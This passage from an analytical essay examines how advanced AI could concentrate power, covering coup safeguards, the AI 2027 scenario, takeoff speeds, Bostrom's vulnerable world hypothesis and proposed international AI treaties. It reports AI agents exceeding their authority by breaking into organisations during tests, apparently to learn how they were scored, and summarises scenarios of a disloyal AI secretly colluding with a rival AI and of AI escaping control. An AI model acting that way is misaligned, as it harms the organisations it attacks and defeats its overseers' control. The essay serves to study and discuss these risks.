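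Incidents in 2026 give plotters further reason for doubt. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. According to Reuters, OpenAI then shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

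These systems went beyond their authority while working on assigned tasks, and none of them refused an order because it was wrong. Plotters might like a system that ignores legal limits to get a job done, but it could also ignore the limits they set. The incidents suggest that precise control is difficult with current methods, but they are little evidence that AI would defend a constitution. They were also costly and embarrassing for the developers, who now have strong reasons to make their systems more obedient.

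### Safeguards and who could remove them

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against each of the three developments. The last column of the table shows who could probably weaken each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Main danger it addresses | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that AI must follow the law and refuse to help with coups | AI loyal to an office-holder | The developer; if the rule is in a government contract, both parties together |
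| Independent audits of models, training data and code | Hidden loyalties | The developer, unless the law requires audits |
| Access to the best AI for boards, employees, auditors and legislators from several parties | Exclusive access | Whoever runs the AI project |
| Several suppliers of military AI, with no one person commanding enough of it for a coup | All three | The head of state and senior officers, unless the law prevents them |

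They also advise governments not to merge AI development into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project would leave the army dependent on one supplier, and there might be nobody outside the project with AI good enough to inspect its work.

One objection is that the people most able to stage a coup are also the most able to remove the safeguards. A president could dismiss inspectors, and a chief executive could demand unrestricted access. The paper accepts that this is a real risk but gives three replies. One person can't remove every safeguard, because some depend on another institution. Safeguards are also harder to remove if they work efficiently and people understand the reasons for them. And a leader might consider a coup only if an easy opportunity appeared, so safeguards that can't stop a determined plotter might still keep that leader from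 becoming one.

The first reply is the strongest, but it works only while the institutions remain independent. For example, Anthropic kept its restrictions in its dispute with the Pentagon, but the government could buy from other companies instead. Having several suppliers prevents any one company from controlling the army's AI, but it also lets a government choose the supplier with the fewest restrictions. A law that bound every supplier would remove that choice, although the government would have to enforce it against itself.

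Some safeguards also conflict with other aims. Sharing the best AI widely would prevent a few people from monopolising it, but could help terrorists or foreign spies. Davidson and colleagues would make AI for strategy and persuasion public where possible. They would restrict systems for hacking and weapons research, and have several independent people monitor their use. They also recommend sharing the best systems with foreign officials, journalists and academics, but a country trying to outgrow or disarm its rivals would be especially reluctant to do this.

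Someone must also decide what the rules mean in unclear cases. If AI systems always deferred to a committee, or even to a supreme court, its members could use the AI to seize power. People don't obey courts that completely today. If a court declared itself the government, the army would probably ignore it. The paper suggests training AI to predict what such a committee would decide if its members were acting reasonably and in good faith, but admits that this is hard to define. It also recommends testing both the rules and the AI on a great many unusual cases before anyone relies on them.

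They want the safeguards in place before AI can seriously help a plotter. Even powerful leaders have a reason to agree to this now, since none can be sure who will control the best AI then. Agreement will be harder to reach once one of them has a clear lead.

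## The AI 2027 scenario and the speed of consolidation

A small group that had taken over the leading country would still need time to use its AI to gain control of the world, and rivals could use that time to catch up or fight back. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how long this might take. In its "slowdown" ending, a committee of ten to twenty Americans has a superintelligence within about six months of taking charge, and a world government under American control forms roughly two years after that.

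### A forecast with a chosen outcome

AI 2027 is meant as a forecast, not a recommendation. Its authors aim for "predictive accuracy" but admit that much of the scenario is guesswork. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Lifland and his co-authors first wrote a "race" ending, in which AI escapes human control, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. They found this harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The slowdown ending is therefore their best guess about how people might stay in control, and gives little indication of how likely that is. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by MIRI, objects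 that this ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". Lifland and his co-authors themselves say that it makes optimistic assumptions about getting AI to obey.

They don't want events to go this way either. In July 2026 they proposed that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, which would spread the change over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### From a committee vote to a world government

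The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* runs as follows:

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| October 2027 | A leaked memo warns that OpenBrain's best AI may be working against the company. The government sets up an Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain switches to a weaker AI whose reasoning people can read. |
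| November 2027 | The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five competitors' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. |
| December 2027 | OpenBrain has lost its lead. The United States and China consider a deal but don't make one. |
| January 2028 | OpenBrain trains an AI that has the goals its developers intended. |
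| February 2028 | OpenBrain regains a small lead. The president decides to race China, and both countries open special zones for robot factories. |
| March 2028 | The committee gives both main American parties equal access to AI for the coming election. |
| April 2028 | OpenBrain has a superintelligence. |
| May 2028 | The robot factories are running. The new robot army is very advanced but much smaller than human armies. |
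| June 2028 | American diplomats warn China that its AI is probably disloyal, but the Chinese government isn't persuaded. |
| July 2028 | The Chinese AI, which is in fact disloyal, secretly makes a deal with the American one. Both governments accept a peace treaty that the two systems negotiated. |
| August to October 2028 | Both countries begin replacing their AI chips with chips that can run only treaty-abiding AI. |
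| November 2028 | The vice-president wins the presidential election. |
| 2029 | Robots become common, and the government runs an AI surveillance system. |
| About 2030 | Protests in China lead to a bloodless coup, helped by the country's own AI, and then to elections. Similar events follow elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government that carries the United Nations' name. |

From November 2027, the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Its main power is over the Spec, the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Nobody may change the Spec without the full committee's approval. Each member can read everything the others ask the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest.

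These rules protect the members from one another but give nobody else a say. They also leave the president with a great deal of power. He consults the committee before deciding to race China, but the decision is his, and it affects the rest of the world more than any change to the Spec.

Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The slowdown ending leaves open whether the concentration of power is irreversible. The committee might split, and some members might ask Congress to take control of the AI, which could eventually return power to the public. Or the committee might keep its power, probably indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues think its members would already have settled this among themselves in 2028, even if outsiders couldn't tell.

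The world government would probably be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but people would not control everything. Under the secret deal, the disloyal Chinese AI gets a share of the resources in space. The AI that enforces the treaty must also put the treaty above any later human order, so even a unanimous committee could not easily change the terms.

### Four stages of consolidation

To rule the world, the committee needs better AI than its rivals, factories to make what the AI designs, a way to force other states to obey, and an administration that can govern them. The table lists approximate dates for each stage in the scenario.

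| Stage | Dates in the scenario | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lead | November 2027 to April 2028 | 5 months |
| Production | February 2028 to 2029 | 1 year |
| Coercive power | May 2028 to 2030 | 2 years |
| Administration | October 2028 to 2030 or later | At least 2 years |

The stages overlap, so the whole process takes two to three years. That is fast compared with Sytsma's simulations for RAND, in which a leader with an intelligence explosion typically took about ten years to become 100 times richer than its follower.

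### What a six-month lead is worth

As with economic output, the length of a lead in AI means little unless we also know how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every four months, a developer that is six months ahead has AI 2.8 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI 64 times as capable.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
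|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a fast takeoff, meaning a fast passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, favours a single project. The speed of a takeoff depends on how much effort goes into improving the AI, divided by how hard the AI is to improve. Once the AI does most of this work itself, each improvement adds to the effort, and progress may suddenly accelerate. If the takeoff lasts only days, a project that begins a few weeks before its closest competitor will finish before the competitor starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together and learn from one another. Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting months or years could lead to either outcome.

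Christiano argued in 2018 that the change would be gradual. Many developers are competing to build useful AI, so before anyone has a system that can transform the world, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The leader's rivals would then be richer and have nearly as good AI when the most powerful systems arrived. Even in this "slow" takeoff, the world economy would have to grow about 19 per cent a year, far faster than it ever has.

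Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that gradual change could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage, because when progress speeds up everywhere, a lead of the same length represents more new technology. He later gave Davidson the example of a world where everything moves 100 times faster than normal, so a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress. He asked what Israel's army could do to an American army from 50 years earlier.

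His argument requires the leader to stay six months ahead while everything accelerates. If followers could also copy 100 times faster, as Davidson suggested, they would need about two days to reproduce a technology that once took them six months. A leader can also give up its advantage by being careful. In August 2027, OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent and its research runs at 25 times the normal speed, so its lead equals about four years of ordinary progress in algorithms. By December, OpenBrain has gone back to a safer, weaker AI and lost its lead.

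Christiano now expects much faster change. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon, possibly ending in an AI takeover within six to twelve months, and that he wants a pause. If he is right, there will be no time for the four-year doubling of world output he once expected to come first. His earlier claim that competitors would stay close together has held up better so far.

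### How fast AI software could improve

Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the software intelligence explosion with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 10 means a company improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would in ten months without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027 and about 50 in September. The switch to a safer AI reduces it to 20, but it rises to 200 by February 2028.

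These numbers already assume large bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, yet its research goes only four times faster. This is because someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and the experiments need chips.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the supply of chips grows at its usual pace throughout. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. Making algorithms improve ten times faster therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

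Algorithms may also approach a limit. In one of the authors' examples, a multiplier of 100 makes the cost of training a given AI halve every 3.65 days, but progress levels off after five to ten halvings. The cost would fall between 32-fold and 1,000-fold within about five weeks, and further gains would then have to come mainly from more chips. At that point followers could catch up, as Davidson argued.

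In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's work to surpassing everyone at everything in about a year. *AI 2027* estimates that this could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking between about ten weeks and five years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives median estimates for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence of about one year for Kokotajlo and about two for Lifland. In August 2026, they and a colleague lowered their estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff, because a company must spend time training a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm.

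AI would speed up other sciences by different amounts. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. They expect this to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, while drug development and particle physics would be held back by slow or expensive experiments. Weapons development would probably fall in between, since AI could simulate many designs but armies would still want to test them.

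### How fast robots could build robots

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by February 2028 and starts buying car factories and converting them to make robots. American factories make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of that capacity might produce 100,000 robots a month. The company projects a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

Such a jump is easier to imagine than the growth that has to follow it, because the buildings, workers and suppliers already exist. American industry converted its car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War. After the conversion, further growth depends on how quickly robots can build new factories. The authors have no direct evidence for this, so they compare it with things that already grow or reproduce:

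| Comparison | Time |
|---|---|
| The world economy doubles | About 20 years |
| The fastest-growing national economies double | Less than 10 years |
| A car factory produces its own weight in cars | Less than a year |
| Some plants and insects double in number | Weeks |
| Bacteria double in number | Hours |

The car factory is the closest comparison, but to copy itself it would need to make machine tools, chips and a building as well as cars, and something would have to mine the metal. Plants and bacteria do make complete copies of themselves, which shows that fast reproduction is physically possible, but we can infer little from them about how soon anyone could achieve it with machines.

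The scenario itself is less extreme than the shortest times in the table. Economic growth speeds up about 32-fold (1.5 orders of magnitude) over a few years. If the economy doubles every 20 years at the start, it doubles about every seven and a half months at the end. This is somewhat faster than Davidson's estimate that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI.

Energy could become a problem even at that pace. Suppose a robot economy starts with 1 per cent of the American electricity supply and uses twice as much each time it doubles. After seven doublings, or a little over four years, it would need more than the whole supply. It would have to build power stations as fast as it built robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the factories to produce solar panels in advance, and the special zones would have few planning rules to delay construction. But power plants take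 years to build today, as the economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out, so a leader might have excellent designs for robots long before it could power many of them.

### Armies and ministries

In the slowdown ending, the Chinese government relies on a disloyal AI for advice and military work, and the AI betrays it. The United States never defeats China's armed forces. American strength improves the terms of the deal, but the transfer of power depends mostly on China's mistake in trusting the AI.

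If China's AI were loyal, the committee would have a much harder task. In February 2028 the American multiplier is 200, not far above China's 150. China would also still have nuclear weapons, and its leaders are already making vague threats of war. The United States would have to find a way to disarm China or accept a treaty that left the Chinese government in place. The scenario covers all other countries, including nuclear-armed Russia, in a few sentences, so its estimate of two years for this stage is little more than a guess.

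Administration could take longer still. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, objects in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* that nobody can just drop a superintelligent computer into armies and governments that have evolved over decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even in the Covid emergency, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. This may be because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, a notice period that faster research would not have shortened.

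A government could change such rules, and a dictator could ignore them. In the scenario, AI systems are working inside the American drug regulator by October 2028, and new treatments reach patients faster than ever before. Foreign countries would be harder to run. The new rulers would need officials or machines that knew local laws and languages, and enough cooperation or force to make people obey. A disloyal AI in another country's ministries could also help, but only if that country had already given it the work.

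### The scenario compared with 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace on the measures they could check. By July, they had raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In August, their research group, the AI Futures Project, gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in the supply of chips and researchers to slow, which moved their dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

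The race between companies is closer than *AI 2027* predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it in late 2025, while the real gap between the top American companies was zero to two months. In a later scenario from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two rivals trail OpenBrain by one month. With gaps this small, several companies might develop superintelligence at almost the same time. The president could still merge them, but more executives would then have the leverage to demand a place on the committee.

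China also hasn't followed the scenario, in which it begins nationalising its AI research in mid-2026 and pools its companies' computing power. The August update found no sign of this. It put Chinese AI about four months behind on one broad index, fairly close to the scenario's six, but said the true gap was probably larger.

It is harder to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. A METR study found that AI made programmers 4 to 20 per cent faster, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may be biased in the other direction, reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI doubled programmers' speed.

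He then used a simple model to predict when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI. The model assumes that the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months, and that the company reaches this point at a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That puts the date in spring 2028, counting from August 2026. If the gain doubled every 3.6 months, roughly the rate Anthropic's surveys imply, the date would be late 2027.

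In November the AI 2027 forecasts moved earlier again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. They now think that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company will probably have AI in 2027 that does better research on its own than the best human researchers could without AI.

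This doesn't contradict the August grading, which covered many other measures. But the change is striking, because in August the speed-up from AI was much further behind the scenario than most of the other measures. The change is based on an estimate with a wide range for a single company, and the authors published their analysis quickly and warned that it might contain errors. Their forecasts have also changed a great deal within a year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at a little under half, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

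All these measurements concern the first stage of consolidation. The scenario has no large robot factories until 2028, so nobody can yet check its timetable for production, military power or government. If AI research speeds up as the authors now expect but factories and power stations still take years to build, the committee could have a superintelligence long before it could force anyone abroad to obey. Its rivals would have those years to build their own AI, protect their nuclear forces or attack.

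## A world authority created by agreement

If a country with superintelligence still needed years to force others to obey, its rivals might use those years to negotiate. States could then give one body control over dangerous technology by treaty. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that some inventions would make a body with such powers necessary. Two detailed proposals apply the idea to AI. One would create a body, jointly controlled by the United States and China, to ban superintelligence. The other would have a group of democracies build superintelligence together. Neither body would be a singleton when it was founded. The second could become one if it succeeded, and six governments might then be enough to direct it. The steps governments and companies took in 2026 fall far short of either proposal.

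### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a drawn ball back, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept us from drawing a black one.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which atomic bombs were easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the imagined history, anyone could have made a bomb from a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have had the same idea, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from its territory. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million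 would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000 attackers.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't watch their people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade.

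| Type of vulnerability | The danger | Bostrom's example | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass and batteries | Policing that stops nearly every attempt, in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | Nuclear forces that reward whoever strikes first | An authority that can restrain states |
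| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight harm | Much worse global warming | An authority that can make every state regulate |
| 0 | The technology has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody else rushes ahead |

AI that made a disarming strike possible would be an example of type 2a, and Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might produce one.

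He thinks gentler remedies would give only partial protection. Halving the number of people willing to commit mass murder, for example, might reduce the type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. On a logarithmic scale, halving the number of attackers covers only about 0.3 of one of those four ranges, so the risk falls by about 7.5 percentage points.

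Bostrom therefore concludes that type 1 would require preventive policing. He imagines everyone wearing cameras and microphones around their necks, while AI checks the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious activity. At $140 a person each year, this system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. But a government that watched its citizens perfectly could still launch a first strike, so type 2a requires an authority above governments. Some dangers would require both. If a single release of a virus could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its people, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone else.

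Bostrom doubts that the world could react in time if it waited for a black ball to appear. A blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication, while a surveillance system would take years to build. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

His argument for having a power strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency doesn't require that power to be created by agreement. He says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower with that strength would be satisfactory in theory.

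### Is the cure worse than the danger?

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says the hypothesis supports surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to its probability. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is moving towards such easy destruction and warns against relying too much on governance. No non-state group is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about engineered viruses, which might need far less equipment.

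The remedy could itself cause a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that a later ruler could still use a surveillance system built only for emergencies. Constant surveillance might also make some people more extreme, adding to the group it was meant to catch. To decide whether the system was worth building, we would have to compare the chance of a black ball that nothing else could stop with the chance of misuse, a comparison Bostrom doesn't attempt.

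Controlling AI might not require such extreme measures yet. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are more like enriched uranium than like glass and batteries. An authority could therefore monitor data centres instead of monitoring everyone. That approach would stop working if better algorithms let people train dangerous AI on home computers.

### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

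The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks a world authority will eventually form whether or not anyone plans it. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he defines a world state as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He sees two pressures leading towards it. As weapons become more destructive, remaining separate becomes more dangerous for states. People and states also struggle to be recognised as equals until they live under an order that guarantees this recognition.

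Wendt describes five stages. In the first, nothing restrains states from conquering one another. In the second, they accept one another's right to exist but still fight limited wars. In the third, they stop using war to settle disputes, and in the fourth, they promise to defend any member against attack. The first four stages are unstable because a state can still abandon the arrangement. In the fifth, states give up that option and accept a binding common authority. They could keep their own governments and even their armies, in a system somewhat like a more complete, worldwide European Union.

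Wendt's world state could be a singleton, although its power would be spread among many institutions. He doubts that an empire created by conquest would last, because its subjects would keep demanding recognition. Advanced AI weakens this argument, since a ruler whose machines did all the work could ignore those demands for much longer.

Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a world government would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. John Rawls agreed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), predicting either a global despotism or a fragile empire with frequent civil wars. Both preferred that free peoples cooperate while keeping their own governments. The political scientist Vaughn Shannon objects that leaders can choose differently at each of Wendt's stages, so no outcome is inevitable.

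The United States and Canada have lived in peace for two centuries without a common government, which suggests that states can have security and recognition without reaching Wendt's last stage, a world state. Nothing guarantees this peace, as Wendt would reply, but a world state could also break up in a civil war. Even if he is right about the very long run, his theory is little help in predicting whether governments can agree on AI within a few years.

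### A ban or a shared project

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a halt that could last for decades. Their main fear is that superintelligence would escape control and kill everyone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes instead that democracies build AGI and then superintelligence together, so that no single country controls it.

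| | Scher and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Members | All states if possible, led by the United States and China | Nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others may join. |
| Votes | The United States and China must agree, and each has a veto | In proportion to investment, with 52 per cent for the United States |
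| Limit on training AI | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²² | Approval needed above 10²⁷ operations |
| Chips | Any group equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a monitored facility | The project's data centres are half in the United States and half in other founding countries |
| Inspection | Inspectors at data centres, interviews with researchers, and up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country | Oversight of members' own large training runs |
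| Enforcement | Sanctions, then action to disrupt a forbidden project | Exclusion from AI-related trade |
| Cost of staying outside | No access to AI chips | No share of profits or access to the project's AI if the country trains forbidden models |

The MIRI limit is a thousand times lower than Forethought's. It would already forbid repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times as many operations, although people could still use existing models. A group of 16 H100s costs about $500,000. Even at full theoretical speed, it would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit:

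10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

Better algorithms would shorten that time. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If this continued, one chip could do the work of 16 of today's chips after about two and a half years, and inspectors would have to look for single chips. The draft therefore bans research that makes AI more capable, AI cheaper to train, or AI chips more efficient. It acknowledges that banning research is normally a bad idea, but suggests that this ban might be feasible because only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies.

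Inspectors would also have to find chips that people had already bought. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a system in which states report the location of every advanced AI chip, and each chip has a unique identifier. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips in undeclared places. Someone who hid a large stock before the system began would be the hardest to catch, so MIRI's draft would also use intelligence agencies, records of electricity use and rewards for whistleblowers.

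The draft is weakest against its two leading members. A short-notice inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block one on its own territory. Bernard Baruch wanted to deny the great powers this protection in 1946. The two countries could still watch each other with satellites and spies, and either could leave the agreement or retaliate if it found cheating. But existing chips would remain in place, so a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before the others could respond. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but they would lose the benefits of today's AI.

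Forethought bases its proposal on Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up to run a worldwide satellite network. Countries that used the network more had more votes. Forethought's proposal gives the United States a majority of the votes, because Forethought doubts that the American government would otherwise join. Ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which rules the AI follows and when to release it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

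The two-thirds rule protects the other countries less than it seems to. The other eight founders would together have 15 per cent of the shares. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that obeyed the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only countries' votes, the American share would be:

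52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5 per cent

The United States alone would then have two-thirds of the votes. Only the requirement for six founders would restrain it, and Forethought's draft treaty text omits that requirement.

The physical safeguards might therefore matter more than the votes. All nine founders would have switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, each would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six would have to cooperate to decrypt it. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had AGI. But half of the computers would be on US soil, and American engineers might find a way to copy the model while it was running.

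The American government might still prefer to build AGI alone. Forethought thinks that allies could persuade it by sharing the cost and guaranteeing its supply of chips, or by threatening to withhold the machines that make them. The threat is credible only if the allies act together, since any one of them could make a separate deal with Washington. A shared project might also be slow and bureaucratic. Forethought supports the idea only tentatively. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), it describes most of its research on the subject as unfinished and says it has no current plans to continue it.

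### How a regulator could become a ruler

MIRI's authority would have neither of the powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton. It could stop states from building one technology, but they would keep their armies, taxes and territory. It would also have no supreme decision-maker, because China and the United States could each block the other. But if those two governments always acted together, the rest of the world might find it hard to tell the arrangement from rule by a single power.

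Forethought's project would begin as a company that governments own. But if it succeeded, it would have the only superintelligence, which might let it defeat any rival. It would promise to respect every law-abiding country's sovereignty and to give each a fair share of newly valuable resources. To keep the second promise, the project would have to influence who gets those resources, perhaps including those in space. That influence comes close to the control over territory in Bostrom's definition. The project would become a singleton only if its AI also overcame the nuclear deterrents of countries such as China and Russia.

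Several powers could move either body in that direction:

- **Its own means of force.** The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a nuclear plant, but only states can punish a violator. An authority with robot forces or superior cyberweapons would not need to ask them.
- **Its own income.** MIRI's authority would depend on contributions from the countries on its council. Forethought's project could earn profits from much of the world's work.
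- **The right to widen its own remit.** Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical staff could change the limits on training, chips and research at once if a delay would be dangerous. The changes would lapse after 30 days unless both leading countries approved them.
- **Members that can't afford to leave.** A state would be reluctant to give up chips and AI services once its economy depended on them.

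Exclusive control of superintelligence would matter most, because it could supply both the force and the income. MIRI's proposal is therefore safer in one respect, since nobody would have such a system. But the halt is meant to end one day, and one suggested condition for ending it is a globally monitored project to develop AI. The halt could therefore lead to a body much like Forethought's, with more members.

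A very small number of people might direct either body. In the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese leaders could together appoint or dismiss the head of the staff, set the budget and choose which other countries joined their discussions. In Forethought's project, the American government would decide ordinary questions, and six heads of government could decide the largest ones if they had enough votes. The project's nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's people.

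The staff could gain power too, because delegates can judge only what somebody reports to them. The American company COMSAT managed Intelsat for its first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. A company that ran a shared AGI project would understand the AI far better than the delegates did, and might be able to give it a hidden loyalty. MIRI's draft would reduce this danger by making the staff pass everything they learn to both leading governments, which would also do their own checks.

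If the authority used AI to inspect data centres, advise its delegates and eventually enforce its decisions, whoever could change the AI's instructions might have more power than anyone with a vote. Forethought would require a two-thirds vote to change the main limits on those instructions, which would forbid the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. But before the AI became too capable for people to check, someone would have to verify that it followed those limits.

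Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would create opportunities for authoritarian abuse, since it would centralise computers and track researchers. They reply that without it, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence, which would be worse. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is coming soon. If it is decades away or impossible, the agreement would give governments new powers without protecting people from any current danger.

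### The agreements of 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China took a first step towards an agreement. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* that they would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and hold regular talks, though the two governments used different names for the talks. The announcement did not limit training, grant anyone the right to inspect data centres or create a body that could vote. The channel could still be useful, since a government that detected a strange cyberattack could ask the other about it before retaliating.

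The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of six technology companies, is more specific but covers only American firms. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but it would not lose its chips.

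Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to proceed, and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators are the closest thing so far to the inspectors in MIRI's draft. However, they work at a company's invitation, whereas MIRI's inspectors could block a training run from starting.

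The second and third of Amodei's steps need governments, because companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law and could not bind their foreign rivals. Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His government has agreed to talk about the dangers of AI but has rejected a slowdown, which is the main thing a binding authority would have to impose.

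*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins. MIRI's researchers don't expect governments to sign their full agreement soon, so they propose starting with measures that build trust and make AI projects more open. The incident channel could be one of these. The next measures would be harder because each government would have to tell the other where its chips are and let foreign inspectors see them.

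## An AI-run institution that keeps its founders' goals

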